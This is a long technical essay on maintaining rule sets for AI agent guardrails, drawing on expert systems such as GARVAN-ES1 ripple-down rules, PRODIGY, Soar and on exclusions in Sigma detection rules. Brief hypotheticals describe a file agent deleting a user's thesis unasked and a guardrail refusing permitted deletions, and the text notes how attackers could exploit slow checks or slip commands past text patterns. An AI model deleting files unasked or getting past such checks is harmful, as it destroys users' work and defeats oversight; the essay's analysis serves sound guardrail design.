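Developers of the older tools knew about this problem. EVA, another Lockheed program, had a way to declare two terms synonyms. Zhang and Luqi list 18 patterns of inconsistency, six of which involve conditions with the same meaning but different wording, such as "father" and "male parent". Conclusions can also conflict without sharing any words, as when one rule sends a patient to the emergency room and another to the waiting room. In all these cases, somebody had to tell the checker how the terms were related.

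A language model can often infer this by itself. It may also use facts that nobody has declared, and so find conflicts that a formal checker would miss. But a model that reports no conflict may have overlooked one, whereas a formal checker's report guarantees that there are no conflicts of the kind it looks for.

Even a small error rate also produces many false reports when there are many pairs to check. Suppose a set of 500 plain-language rules contains 20 real conflicts among its 124,750 pairs. If a model finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs, it will produce about 1,250 false reports. Fewer than one report in 60 would be correct, and a maintainer would probably stop reading them.

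Comparing all pairs of 6,200 rules would also take 222 days of model time at one second per judgement, though a developer could run many judgements in parallel.

ONCOCIN's first step, grouping, would reduce both problems. Splitting the 500 rules into 25 groups of 20, each for a different kind of action, would leave only 4,750 pairs to judge and about 50 false reports. But a rule sorted into the wrong group would never be compared with the rules it conflicts with. AgentGuard's separate fields for the condition, the prohibited action and the exception would make sorting easier.

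Vaguely worded rules are harder to check for overlap. One ONCOCIN rule applied to white blood cell counts from 1,500 up to, but not including, 2,000, so the checker could determine exactly where it met the next rule. The rules "refuse large deletions" and "allow routine clean-up" have no such boundary. Whether they overlap depends on how the guard model interprets "large" and "routine" in each case, and a second model that compares the rules may interpret those words differently.

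Asking the comparing model for an example instead of an opinion would help. If it flags two rules as conflicting, it can write a request to which both should apply, and the developers can test whether the guardrail applies both. ONCOCIN's tables gave the same kind of evidence, because each report pointed to a particular combination of conditions. A working example confirms the overlap and gives the maintainer a specific case to fix, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the rules are compatible.

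## GARVAN-ES1 and ripple-down rules

The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1, another medical program, in Sydney, tested each edit against past patients' cases, whereas ONCOCIN's checker compared rules with each other. The maintainers' difficulties with GARVAN-ES1 led to ripple-down rules, a method that turns each correction into an exception to the rule that produced the error.

### A program that was never finished

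GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute, a medical research centre, and added comments to the reports sent to general practitioners. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) counts it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Staff maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* (Gaines and Compton) reports that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. By then it was difficult to maintain, and developers could add only about two rules a day.

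The maintainers kept every case that had required a change to the rules, and called these cornerstone cases. After each edit, they reran them all to see whether any verdict had changed. This caught edits that broke old cases, but the maintainer still had to find another edit that satisfied both the old cases and the new one.

Rules that began as simple pieces of knowledge became complicated and confusing. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) gives the example of a rule after three years of maintenance. The program never stopped needing additions. A straight line fitted its growth about as well as a slowly flattening curve, and the institute retired the program before anyone could tell which was right.

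Compton and Jansen trace the difficulty to experts' tendency to justify why a decision is correct rather than report how they reached it. The justification depends on the context. For example, "You can delete that, it's temporary" is a good reason when two people are looking at a cache file, but it is wrong as a rule about every temporary file.

### How one rule grew

Compton, Horn and colleagues (1988), in *Maintaining an expert system*, outlined a way to keep the context. When the program gives a wrong verdict, the correction goes as follows:

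1. The program identifies the rule that decided the case.
2. It displays the new case beside the case stored with that rule and lists the differences.
3. The expert chooses one or more differences as the condition of a new rule. The condition must hold for the new case and not for the stored one.
4. The program attaches the new rule as an exception to the rule that erred, and stores the new case with it.

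Nobody edits the old rule. Gaines and Compton give an example from the rebuilt thyroid program, which numbered its diagnoses. One rule gave diagnosis 32 when T3 and FTI, two measures of thyroid hormone, were both low. Three patients' cases then led to exceptions to that rule. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

| Patient | Diagnosis from the existing rules | Correct diagnosis | Condition of the new rule |
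|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 11 | TSH is high |
| 41 | 11 | 15 | The patient is sick |
| 79 | 32 | 14 | TSH is missing, and the record says "hypothyroid" and "sick" |

The second exception is attached to the first, so it applies only when TSH is high. Patient 41 differed from patient 25 in two other relevant ways, and the expert could have used any or all of the three differences. The original rule still has only two conditions. Someone editing it directly would have had to consider more past cases, including those decided by the rule above it.

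### Three corrections to a deletion rule

The same method works for a file agent's guardrail. Suppose rule 0 allows every action and rule 1, an exception to it, blocks deletions. Rule 1 is stored with case A, in which the agent deleted a thesis from the Documents folder without being asked.

- *First correction.* The agent tries to delete a temporary file in the Downloads folder (case B). Rule 1 refuses, and the user reports a needless refusal. The thesis was not a temporary file, so the maintainer adds rule 2, which allows the deletion of temporary files.
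- *Second correction.* The agent deletes a temporary file that a word processor has open, and the user loses unsaved work (case C). Rule 2 had allowed this. No program had the file in case B open, so the maintainer adds rule 3 as an exception to rule 2.
- *Third correction.* The user asks the agent to delete an old report (case D), and rule 1 refuses. Nobody had asked for the deletion in case A, so the maintainer adds rule 4, a second exception to rule 1.

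The rules now form a tree:

- Rule 0: allow every action.
  - Rule 1: refuse deletions. (Case A)
    - Rule 2: allow if the file is temporary. (Case B)
      - Rule 3: refuse if another program has the file open. (Case C)
    - Rule 4: allow if the user asked for the deletion. (Case D)

The guardrail starts at the top rule. At each rule it reaches, it checks the exceptions in order and moves to the first one whose condition holds. When no exception applies, it returns the verdict of the rule it has reached. Exactly one rule decides each case, so two rules can't give conflicting verdicts, and the guardrail doesn't need a separate priority order.

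Rule 4 can change the verdict only on actions that rule 1 would otherwise have decided. Case A is the only such case stored, and rule 4 doesn't apply to it. The guardrail never tries rule 4 in cases B and C, because rule 2 applies first. All the earlier cases therefore keep their verdicts, and the maintainer has to check only case A, however large the tree is.

### What the stored cases can't protect

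The guarantee covers only the stored cases. In the first correction, the two files were also in different folders, so the condition "if the file is in the Downloads folder" would have passed the same test. The agent could then have deleted a tax return from that folder. The test rules out conditions that would change a stored verdict, but the expert has to know which of the remaining differences is the real reason.

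*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes one remedy, a program that warns people whenever a case differs from those it has processed before, so that nobody needs to write rules for situations that may never arise. A guardrail could similarly require a person's approval for a new tool's first deletion. However, irrelevant differences can cause needless warnings. Richards describes an earlier version that needed filters, for instance to stop it from checking whether male patients were ovulating.

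The same condition can also appear in the tree more than once. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete a temporary file that is open in a word processor, and wants it deleted anyway. Rule 3 blocks the deletion. Rule 4 would allow it, but the guardrail never checks rule 4 because rule 2 applied first. The maintainer has to add rule 5 under rule 3, with the same condition as rule 4.

A later version, multiple classification ripple-down rules, tries every branch and can return several conclusions. This is useful when a blood test needs more than one comment, but several rules can make the same mistake. In Richards's example, two rules identify a toad as a frog, and each needs its own exception. Commercial versions can copy the first correction to the other rules automatically. Richards cites practical and simulation studies in which corrections were usually only two or three rules deep, and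 concludes that repetition is not a major problem in practice. For a guardrail, however, trying every branch could produce both "allow" and "refuse" for the same action, which would bring back the need for a priority order.

Changes that affect the whole rule set are also awkward. Richards describes five rules that each identify an animal. If the expert later wants the program to report the animal's class as well, such as "mammal", a tree that allows one conclusion per case needs an override for every rule and grows to ten rules. The version that allows several conclusions needs eight. A company that wanted its guardrail to ask for confirmation before deletions it now allows would have a similar problem, because the permissions are spread over several branches.

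Another variant, nested ripple-down rules, lets maintainers define a concept once and use it in many rules, so a guardrail could have a single definition of "important file". But Richards quotes its developers, Beydoun and Hoffmann, as warning that a local change to one concept can make the rest of the set inconsistent. Simple trees contain repetition partly because they keep each edit local.

In the purest form of the method, nobody ever changes or deletes a rule, so old exceptions also stay. If the word processor starts saving its work continuously, rule 3 no longer prevents any harm, but it still blocks deletions. A maintainer can disable a rule by attaching an exception that always applies, but this makes the set even larger. Some versions count how often each rule fires and how often experts accept its conclusion. These counts would help find suspect exceptions, which are also a problem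 in other rule sets, such as Sigma's security rules.

### Ten years of thyroid cases

Gaines and Compton studied how fast a rule set would have decayed without maintenance, using 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990. They sorted the cases by date and divided them into eight equal groups. They then used Induct, a program that builds ripple-down rules from labelled cases, to produce a rule set from each group, and tested each rule set on the other groups.

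| Rules built from | Errors on the next group | Errors two groups later | Errors three groups later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4.3% | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Group 2 | 5.7% | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| Group 3 | 8.2% | 12.9% | 12.8% |
| Group 4 | 6.3% | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Group 5 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

The error rates of the rules from the first two groups more than doubled over the next three groups, while the rules from group 5 hardly decayed. Gaines and Compton link the greatest disruption, in 1984, to new hospital procedures introduced when development of the expert system began. The table describes rule sets that Induct produced afterwards, not the accuracy of GARVAN-ES1. Nobody edited these rule sets between tests, so the table is still good evidence that rules can decay because of changes around them.

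Menzies calls the program's domain static because the laboratory unit it served didn't change. The data are inconsistent with this description for the early years but fit it fairly well for the later ones. After GARVAN-ES1 entered routine use in 1984, much of its growth probably came from distinctions the experts had not yet written down. XCON's maintainers, by contrast, had to keep up with new products. A guardrail could therefore keep growing even if its tools and users stayed the same.

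Stored cases can also go out of date. The rules built from group 5 gave the wrong diagnosis for 21% of the cases in group 1, possibly because practice or record-keeping had changed. A maintainer who insists on keeping every old verdict may keep some that are no longer right. If a company decides that its agent may now delete old customer files, any stored case where the agent refused to do so must be relabeled before it can be used as a test.

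### Making the rule set smaller

Gaines and Compton report that rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules cut it from about 650 rules to 550 simpler ones, and that the rate of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefits, because the people rebuilding it already had years of cases and a working program.

The 550 rules were still more than the data required. From the same 9,514 cases, Induct produced 174 rules in 154 seconds that gave the recorded diagnosis in every case. The gap is smaller when measured in conditions, since the manual set had 731 and Induct's had 478. The expert usually chose the fewest conditions needed to separate two cases, which led to many short rules.

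Induct had the advantage of seeing all the cases together, whereas the expert responded to one error at a time. It judges a rule by the chance that a random selection of cases would do at least as well. If a rule selects *s* cases and gets *c* of them right, and a share *p* of all the cases has the rule's verdict, this chance is

*r = Σ C(s, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to i = s*

where *C(s, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *s*. Suppose half of all deletions are harmful. A rule that selects ten deletions, nine of them harmful, has an *r* of about 1%. A rule that correctly selects a single harmful deletion has an *r* of 50%, so that one success is almost no evidence for the rule.

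The smaller set was not clearly more accurate. In a separate test, Induct learned from 8,000 cases and made errors on 2.3% of the other 1,514, compared with 2.8% for the manual rules. The difference is about seven cases and could be due to chance.

Gaines and Compton suggest having experts write the rules while there are few cases and having a program condense them later. The program needs a large collection of labelled cases, not just the one stored with each rule. Those cases must also include the right attributes, because Induct can use only attributes already in the data, while experts sometimes add a new one when they write a rule. If a guardrail never records whether the user asked for a deletion, Induct could not learn rule 4 from any number of its cases.

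### Long use in pathology laboratories

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which interpreted pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from about 1990. Menzies reports that it covered 20% of human biochemistry, that its diagnoses were 99% accurate, and that maintaining a system of 2,000 rules took a few minutes a day. An expert was to review its output daily, and its users budgeted permanently for maintenance because they expected never to finish the rules.

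Pacific Knowledge Systems later sold the method to laboratories as Labwizard. By Richards's count, 14 laboratories had built about 100 rule sets with it by 2009 and processed about 30 million patient reports. Experts took about a minute to add a rule, even to sets with thousands of rules. UNSW's page on the method, *Ripple Down Rules*, describes one laboratory where pathologists had written over 16,000 rules as a small addition to their normal duties. At a minute per rule, that is about 270 hours of work.

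*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) examined the company's logs and found that experts kept adding rules for years, and could add them very quickly whatever the size or age of the rule set. The logs don't show how many of the rules were necessary, since a repeated exception takes as little time to add as a useful one.

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Compton co-invented it, Richards has developed extensions to it, and the logs belong to a company that sells it. The figures may also leave out laboratories that stopped using the software. The claim about speed is still fairly convincing, because it rests on years of logged use and the structure of the tree explains it. The claim about accuracy is weaker, because a pathologist who approves hundreds of routine comments a day could overlook some wrong ones, so the 99% may be too high.

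### Exceptions written by a language model

A guardrail that generates its own rules could store cases without using the tree, and check each new rule against them. Ming and colleagues similarly check a retrained guardrail against earlier threats. With 500 stored cases and one second per judgement, checking a rule would take about eight minutes.

The collection must include harmless cases, or a rule that refused every request would pass the test. The thyroid experts didn't have this problem, because they corrected whichever diagnosis was wrong. Hu and Hooi's defence would store only attacks, but the pairs in Choi and colleagues' Membrane would provide both attacks and harmless cases.

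Plain-language conditions also weaken the guarantee, because a language model may not judge them the same way each time. A mistake near the top of the tree sends the case down a branch that lacks the right exception. If the model judges each condition correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges four in a row correctly about 92% of the time. The developers would need to run each stored case several times, and repeat those runs whenever they changed the model.

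The hardest step to automate is the expert's choice of condition. A language model that compares cases A and B might choose the Downloads folder as the relevant difference, and the stored cases would not reveal the mistake. More labelled examples, which AutoSpec uses to edit its rules, would help. A person could also approve each exception by reading one new condition and comparing two cases.

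## PRODIGY and Soar: programs slowed by the rules they learned

People wrote every correction to the ripple-down systems, but PRODIGY and Soar, two research programs of the 1980s, generated their own rules from experience. This makes them the closest early counterpart to guardrails that generate a rule after each failure. Both solved puzzles and planning problems, and the rules they learned were usually meant to help them solve later problems faster. But a program could become slower as it learned more rules, even when each rule was correct.

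### How PRODIGY wrote a rule

*Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) describes PRODIGY, a program that planned sequences of actions, such as the moves that rearrange a stack of blocks. At each step it chose which goal to pursue, which action to use and which objects to apply it to. A bad choice could lead to a long search that failed. PRODIGY therefore learned control rules, which selected, rejected or preferred particular choices.

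Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Steven Minton's book about the program, describes the process:

1. PRODIGY picked an instructive decision from a problem it had worked on, such as a choice that had failed.
2. It proved, from its description of the domain, why the choice had to fail.
3. It turned the facts that the proof relied on into the conditions of a new rule.
4. It simplified those conditions to make them cheaper to test.
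5. It monitored the rule on later problems and discarded it if testing it took more time than it was estimated to save.

For example, PRODIGY could learn the rule "Don't try to stack a block on itself" this way. Unlike safety rules that a language model generalises from an incident, PRODIGY's rules were certain to be correct if its description of the domain was correct. Wrong rules therefore can't explain why learning sometimes slowed it down.

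### What a rule has to save

Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, states the condition for a useful rule: its total benefits must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Per decision, the value of a rule is

*U = s × f − m*

where *s* is the average time saved when the rule applies, *f* is the share of decisions where it applies, and *m* is the average time needed to test it. The program has to test the rule at every decision, including the many where it turns out not to apply. The utility problem arises when the learned rules together cost more time than they save.

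Suppose a planner takes 20 milliseconds over an average decision, nearly all of it spent on search. It then learns 200 correct rules. Each saves 50 milliseconds when it applies, applies at one decision in 1,000, and takes 0.1 milliseconds to test:

*U = 50 × 0.001 − 0.1 = −0.05 milliseconds*

Together the 200 rules save 10 milliseconds of search per decision but add 20 milliseconds of testing, so the average decision now takes 30 milliseconds instead of 20. If the planner could test each rule in 0.01 milliseconds, the average would fall to 12 milliseconds.

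This example assumes that the savings add up, but when two rules avoid the same dead end, the planner saves that search only once and still has to test both rules. For this reason, *COMPOSER*, a paper about a later learning system of the same name, defines a rule's utility relative to the planner it is added to. A program that prunes rules therefore has to recalculate the utility of the remaining rules after each deletion, or it may remove both copies of a duplicated rule, such as rules 1 and 4 of the file agent.

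### What PRODIGY gained by discarding rules

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, which was close to its speed with handwritten rules. Minton also compared learning with and without discarding low-value rules. According to Zito-Wolf, the comparison showed that discarding rules and simplifying their conditions were both critical to PRODIGY's performance.

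The speedup may be an underestimate for large problems. *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Minton, 1991) explains that each attempt had a time limit, which the planner without learned rules often reached. On the other hand, Minton arranged the training problems from easy to hard because simpler problems tended to produce more useful rules. The incidents that a guardrail learns from don't arrive in a chosen order. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* also identifies some types of problem that the method failed to speed up.

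PRODIGY was bad at predicting which rules would be useful because it first estimated a rule's value from the one problem that had produced it. *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (Kennedy and De Jong, 2003) cites a set of problems in which 69 rules passed this first test but only 19 proved useful when Minton measured their use. A single example is poor evidence of how often a rule will apply, because the rule always applies to the example it came from. A guardrail that creates a rule after one incident has the same problem.

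Measuring rules in use was better but still imperfect. Zito-Wolf points out that ineffective rules could be credited with some of the savings from good ones, which made the good ones look less valuable. The same could happen in a guardrail that counts how often each rule fires, since several overlapping rules may fire on the same request.

### Five rules that made matching four times slower

Soar was a system meant to have general intelligence. When its existing rules didn't settle what to do next, it set up a subproblem, solved it, and stored the solution as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions were the facts about the original situation that Soar had used to solve the subproblem, and its action was the result. When the same conditions held again, Soar could skip the subproblem. Soar's learning never edited or deleted a chunk, so the rule set could only grow.

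Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared eight tasks before and after learning. They separated the number of actions Soar took from the time it spent per action on matching, which means finding the rules whose conditions hold. These are six of the tasks:

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in matching time per action | Total matching time |
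|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4 times as long |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3.1 times as long |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 1.2 times as long |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | about the same |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times shorter |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times shorter |

In every task, Soar needed far fewer actions after learning. But in the magic square task, five chunks made each action so slow that matching took four times as long overall. The total running time, which includes other work, rose less, from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. Researchers had tried several dozen tasks in Soar, and only the first four in the table produced chunks this slow to match.

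The number of chunks was too small to explain the slowdown, so the cause had to be the cost of matching individual ones. Tambe and colleagues show how this happens with a simplified version of the grid task, in which Soar has to reach a point four steps away. The chunk it learns has four linked conditions: the current point connects to a second point, the second to a third, the third to a fourth, and the fourth to the goal. Every point has four neighbours, so each condition multiplies the number of possibilities by four. The matcher has to consider

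*4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340*

partial matches in a single step. Without the chunk, it considered four per step. Most of the extra work is useless, because the 256 possible paths lead to only 25 places.

### One general rule or twenty-five narrow ones

Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what a rule could express, allowing each attribute only one value. "Connected to" has four values for each point on the grid, so the programmer has to replace it with "up", "down", "left" and "right". The chunk then describes one particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and the matcher considers only four partial matches.

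But the new chunk is also less general. For a path of *p* steps, Soar needs *(p + 1)²* narrow chunks to reach all the places that one general chunk could reach. The total costs are:

| Length of path | Partial matches with one general chunk | Narrow chunks needed | Partial matches with all the narrow chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | (4ᵖ⁺¹ − 4) / 3 | (p + 1)² | p × (p + 1)² |
| 4 | 340 | 25 | 100 |
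| 10 | about 1.4 million | 121 | 1,210 |

In tests on the grid task, Soar learned 142 chunks with the restriction and 17 without it, but its running time after learning was 3.1 seconds instead of 12.7. On the eight-puzzle, it learned 86 chunks instead of 11, and the time fell from 34.6 seconds to 8.9. Tambe and colleagues chose extra practice runs by hand until the narrow chunks covered the same cases as the unrestricted ones, so it is unclear how long Soar would have taken to learn them by itself.

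Merging the 142 grid chunks back into 17 would have quadrupled the running time, even though it would have looked like a successful consolidation. With plain-language rules, merging usually leaves the model less to read, because it has to read every rule in its prompt, however narrow, and merged rules are usually shorter. But a very general rule can still take a lot of work to apply. "Block any series of actions that could expose private data" requires a model to consider many possible series, while "block emails with attachments from the private folder" requires it to look at one action.

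Tambe and colleagues also considered a time limit on matching but rejected it, partly because it might stop a rule that controls an important device at a critical moment. A guardrail with a time limit would have a similar weakness if it allowed any action it hadn't finished checking, and an attacker could exploit this by making the check slow. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* examines a weaker guarantee than the restriction on attributes provides, that using a learned rule never takes more computation than solving the original problem did.

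### Matching more than 100,000 rules

Even if each rule takes little time to match, a large number of them together can slow a program down. Doorenbos (1995) studied this problem in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, using seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules.

Soar used a standard matching method called Rete. It stores which conditions already hold, so it processes only changes to the facts, and it can test a condition shared by several rules just once. McDermott had found that the time XCON took for each step hardly depended on its number of rules. But in Doorenbos's much larger systems, matching time with Rete grew in proportion to the number of rules. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* explains that this was partly because each change to the facts affected more rules as the set grew.

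Much of this work was unnecessary. Suppose a guardrail has 10,000 rules that each combine "the agent deletes a file" with a different special circumstance. When the agent deletes a file, Rete may do some work for every rule, even if none of the circumstances holds. Doorenbos's improved method, Rete/UL, temporarily disconnects the part of a rule that can't produce a match because another part has nothing to match, and reconnects it when the facts change. With 100,000 rules, this made matching about a hundred times faster.

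Doorenbos then measured how long each system took to solve a set of test problems before and after learning:

| System | Seconds with Rete, before and after learning | Seconds with Rete/UL, before and after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 805, 1,641 | 756, 175 |
| Dispatcher | 2,330, 3,253 | 1,950, 574 |
| Merle | 1,256, 13,278 | 959, 624 |
| Sched | 343, 5,531 | 276, 214 |
| Radar | 41, 1,614 | 32, 153 |
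| SCA-Fixed | 55, 2,678 | 55, 67 |
| SCA-Random | 57, 2,254 | 55, 113 |

The first four systems used learning to work faster. With Rete, learning slowed all of them down, but with Rete/UL it made them 1.3 to 4.3 times as fast. The other three used learning to classify things more accurately. They still became slower with Rete/UL, but by much less than with Rete. This is strong evidence that a large set of learned rules doesn't have to be slow, and that some of the earlier slowdowns came from the matching method.

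The result depends on several assumptions. Each rule was quick to match by itself, so Rete/UL doesn't replace the remedy for chunks that are slow to match. A rule's conditions had to match exactly, and all the facts had to fit in main memory. Doorenbos increased the number of rules but not the amount of data they applied to, and did not guarantee worst-case performance.

The two SCA systems show that matching time also depends on how uniform the rules are. Both represent objects by twelve features and learn the same kinds of conditions. SCA-Fixed uses features consistently, so a single test can exclude most of its rules. SCA-Random picks different features for each training example, and it was the only one of the seven systems where matching time still grew in proportion to the number of rules. Rules synthesized from incidents may resemble SCA-Random's, since each is likely to mention whatever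 stood out in its incident. Giving all rules the same fields, as AgentGuard does, would make them easier to index.

Faster matching also doesn't solve every problem caused by extra rules. Kennedy and De Jong object that learned rules can give Soar more options to consider at each step, which Rete/UL doesn't address. In *On the Masking Effect*, Tambe and Rosenbloom describe how, once a learned rule supplies a solution, the program may miss a better one it would have found by working through the problem. A stored refusal could similarly stop an agent from looking for a safe way to do a task.

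### How much of the learning Soar used

Kennedy and De Jong ran Soar for long periods and counted how often it used each chunk:

| Chunks | Physics problems | Learning to classify chess positions | Tank battle simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Used at least once | 756 | 228 | 2,591 |
| Used more than ten times | 31 | 66 | 1,130 |

Soar never used about half of its chunks, but it would be hard to pick these out by age. In the physics task, Soar used its newest chunks most but kept using some from every stage of the 400-problem run.

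Whether the rule set stopped growing depended on how varied the problems were. Four blocks allow 5,329 possible stacking problems, but Soar stopped learning within the first 76 problems in each of five runs. Dispatcher, which routes messages through an office, kept adding chunks at a fairly constant rate over 6,550 problems when Doorenbos never gave it the same problem twice. AIR's stable rule count came from repeated tasks, which resemble the block problems, whereas a guardrail that faces inventive attackers is more like Dispatcher.

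Deleting chunks that Soar doesn't use is reasonable if speed is the only concern. Kennedy and De Jong note that Markovitch and Scott reported benefits from deleting learned rules even at random. Deleting a useful chunk does little harm, because Soar can solve the subproblem again and relearn it. A guardrail that deletes a rule it needs, however, may relearn it only after another harmful incident.

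### The cost of testing plain-language rules

Rete/UL relies on formal conditions that a program can index. A guard model that reads its rules as text has no such index, so it has to read every rule at each check. With 1,000 rules of 40 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), that is 40,000 tokens per check, or 800,000 for a session of 20 actions. A developer can reduce this work by reusing the model's stored computations for the unchanging rule text, but this doesn't make a long list easier to apply accurately.

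Retrieving only a few rules per request reduces computation, as Rete/UL does. But Rete/UL skips only work that can't produce a match, so it never changes which rules fire, while retrieval by similarity can leave out a rule that applies. Such retrieval lowers *m* in the formula but also lowers *f*, because the rule no longer works in every case it covers. AIR's lookup by tool name is safer if it has attached each rule to every relevant tool.

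### Why a safety rule that never fires may be worth keeping

For a safety rule, the benefit is the harm it prevents rather than the time it saves, and the costs include needless refusals. The value per action becomes

*U = h × H − b × B − m*

Here *h* is the share of actions that are harmful and stopped only by this rule, and *H* is the average harm of such an action. *b* is the share of actions the rule blocks needlessly, and *B* is the average loss from each needless block.

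Suppose an agent's guardrail has one rule that protects a company's backups and another that protects draft documents from being overwritten. Over a million actions, they might perform as follows:

| | Backup rule | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented | $500,000 | $500 |
| Cost of needless refusals, at $5 each | $100 (20 refusals) | $1,000 (200 refusals) |
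| Cost of testing | $100 | $100 |
| Net value | +$499,800 | −$600 |

If a program deleted whichever rule fired less often, it would remove the backup rule and keep the draft rule. Frequent firing can even be a sign that a rule is stale, as with rule 2 of the file agent after the home folder becomes scratch space.

It is also very hard to show by observation that the backup rule is unnecessary. If it doesn't fire in 100,000 independent actions, its true firing rate could still be as high as one in 33,000, at 95% confidence. Testing the rule costs $0.0001 per action, so, ignoring needless refusals, it breaks even if it prevents one $500,000 loss in 5 billion actions. A maintainer would need about 15 billion actions without a firing to rule out that rate.

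Even then, a rule that has not fired may still be needed. Attackers may have given up on a trick because the rule blocks it, and they would likely return to it if the rule were deleted. Another rule may be stopping the same actions first, and a maintainer might later delete that one for a different reason.

Better tests are whether the rule's condition can still occur and whether other rules cover all its cases. Rule 5 of the file agent can be deleted because its tool no longer exists, however often the rule used to fire. When neither test justifies deletion, the maintainer can try to lower *m* instead. If an exact check in code can replace the sentence about backups, for instance by refusing any deletion on the backup server, *m* falls almost to zero. The check has to cover every way of deleting a file there, though, or a command may get past it, as one got past Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's text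 patterns.

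## Sigma: nine years of exclusions in security detection rules

A maintainer can narrow a troublesome rule with an exception instead of deleting it. Sigma, a public collection of rules for finding signs of attack in computer logs, has kept every edit in version control for nine years, so its history can show how long these exceptions last. Because people wrote the rules, this record is not evidence of how well a language model would write them.

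Each exclusion makes a rule fire less often, so the rules may miss attacks as exclusions accumulate. This is the opposite of the danger in Hu and Hooi's defence, which drifts towards refusal.

### What an exclusion does

A Sigma rule describes a pattern in a log record, such as one of a program starting or a user logging on. An organisation converts the rule into the language of its security software, which then compares it with every new record. A match raises an alert for an analyst to investigate. Sigma offers more than 3,000 rules, which security engineers review before publication.

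The documentation of Security Onion, a monitoring platform that uses Sigma rules, has a harmless example of an exclusion. A company runs a decoy web server, and a rule raises an alert whenever a machine connects to it. The company's own vulnerability scanner connects every night and sets off the rule, so an administrator excludes the scanner's network address:

*alert = connection to the decoy AND NOT connection from the scanner*

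The rule still fires for every other machine. Like a ripple-down exception, the correction is attached to the rule that produced the error, but the administrator does not have to store the case that prompted the correction.

If the company buys a second scanner, the administrator can add its address to the same exclusion. The rule then has the same conditions as before, but one of them lists two addresses instead of one.

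### Finding exclusions in 8,234 revisions

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured how exclusions accumulated in Sigma up to April 2026. Of 4,204 rules, 2,355 had at least one change to their detection logic, and there were 8,234 such revisions in all. For each revision, a program compared three counts before and after:

- the conditions under a NOT;
- the values listed in those conditions;
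- the conditions that describe what the rule looks for.

The program recorded an added exclusion if the first count rose, or if the first stayed the same and the second rose. In either case, the third count could not rise. This leaves out edits that extend a rule to a new kind of event and add an exclusion to prevent false alarms from the extension. The program recorded the opposite change as a withdrawn exclusion.

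To validate the program, one of the researchers judged 120 revisions without seeing its results. Of the 58 flagged revisions that the researcher could decide, 48 did add an exclusion, a precision of 0.828. The estimated recall of 0.911 is much less certain because it depends on only 35 decided revisions that the program had not flagged, and 13 of those represent a group of 5,861. None of the 13 was a missed exclusion, but that is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21% in the group, which would reduce recall to about half. The researcher couldn't decide 27 of the 120 cases, which suggests that the difference between narrowing a rule and rewriting it is often unclear from the text.

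The program found 1,642 added exclusions and 304 withdrawn ones, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The ratio is still 4.9 to 1 without the twenty busiest days, so bulk edits don't explain the imbalance. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower by this measure and 37 wider, a ratio of 13 to 1.

These ratios would favour additions even if maintainers removed exclusions diligently, because a rule with no exclusions can only gain them. How long each exclusion lasts is a better test.

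### Estimating how long exclusions last

Of the 1,584 exclusions whose duration Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could measure, maintainers had removed 203 by April 2026. Averaging the lifetimes of those 203 would be misleading because it would leave out every exclusion still in place. Some of the remaining exclusions were only a few months old, so the rest can't all be counted as permanent.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids both mistakes. Suppose maintainers add 100 exclusions and remove 10 in the first year. Another 30 are only a year old when the study ends, which leaves 60 to observe in the second year. If maintainers remove 3 of these, the estimated share that survives two years is

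*(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 3/60) = 85.5%*

The 30 newer exclusions count towards the first year's estimate but not the second's. Applied to Sigma, the method gives these estimates:

| Time since the exclusion was added | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

An exclusion that has lasted a year therefore has about a 96% chance of lasting at least two more.

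Dhananjeyan and Kumaran regard 86.7% as a minimum, because their program can count the removal of one exclusion as the removal of another. But the program can also miss removals, which would make the figure too high. It treats an exclusion as removed only when the rule's counts fall back to where they were before the addition. If a rule gains five exclusions and then loses the first, the counts remain higher than at the start, and the program records the first as still in force.

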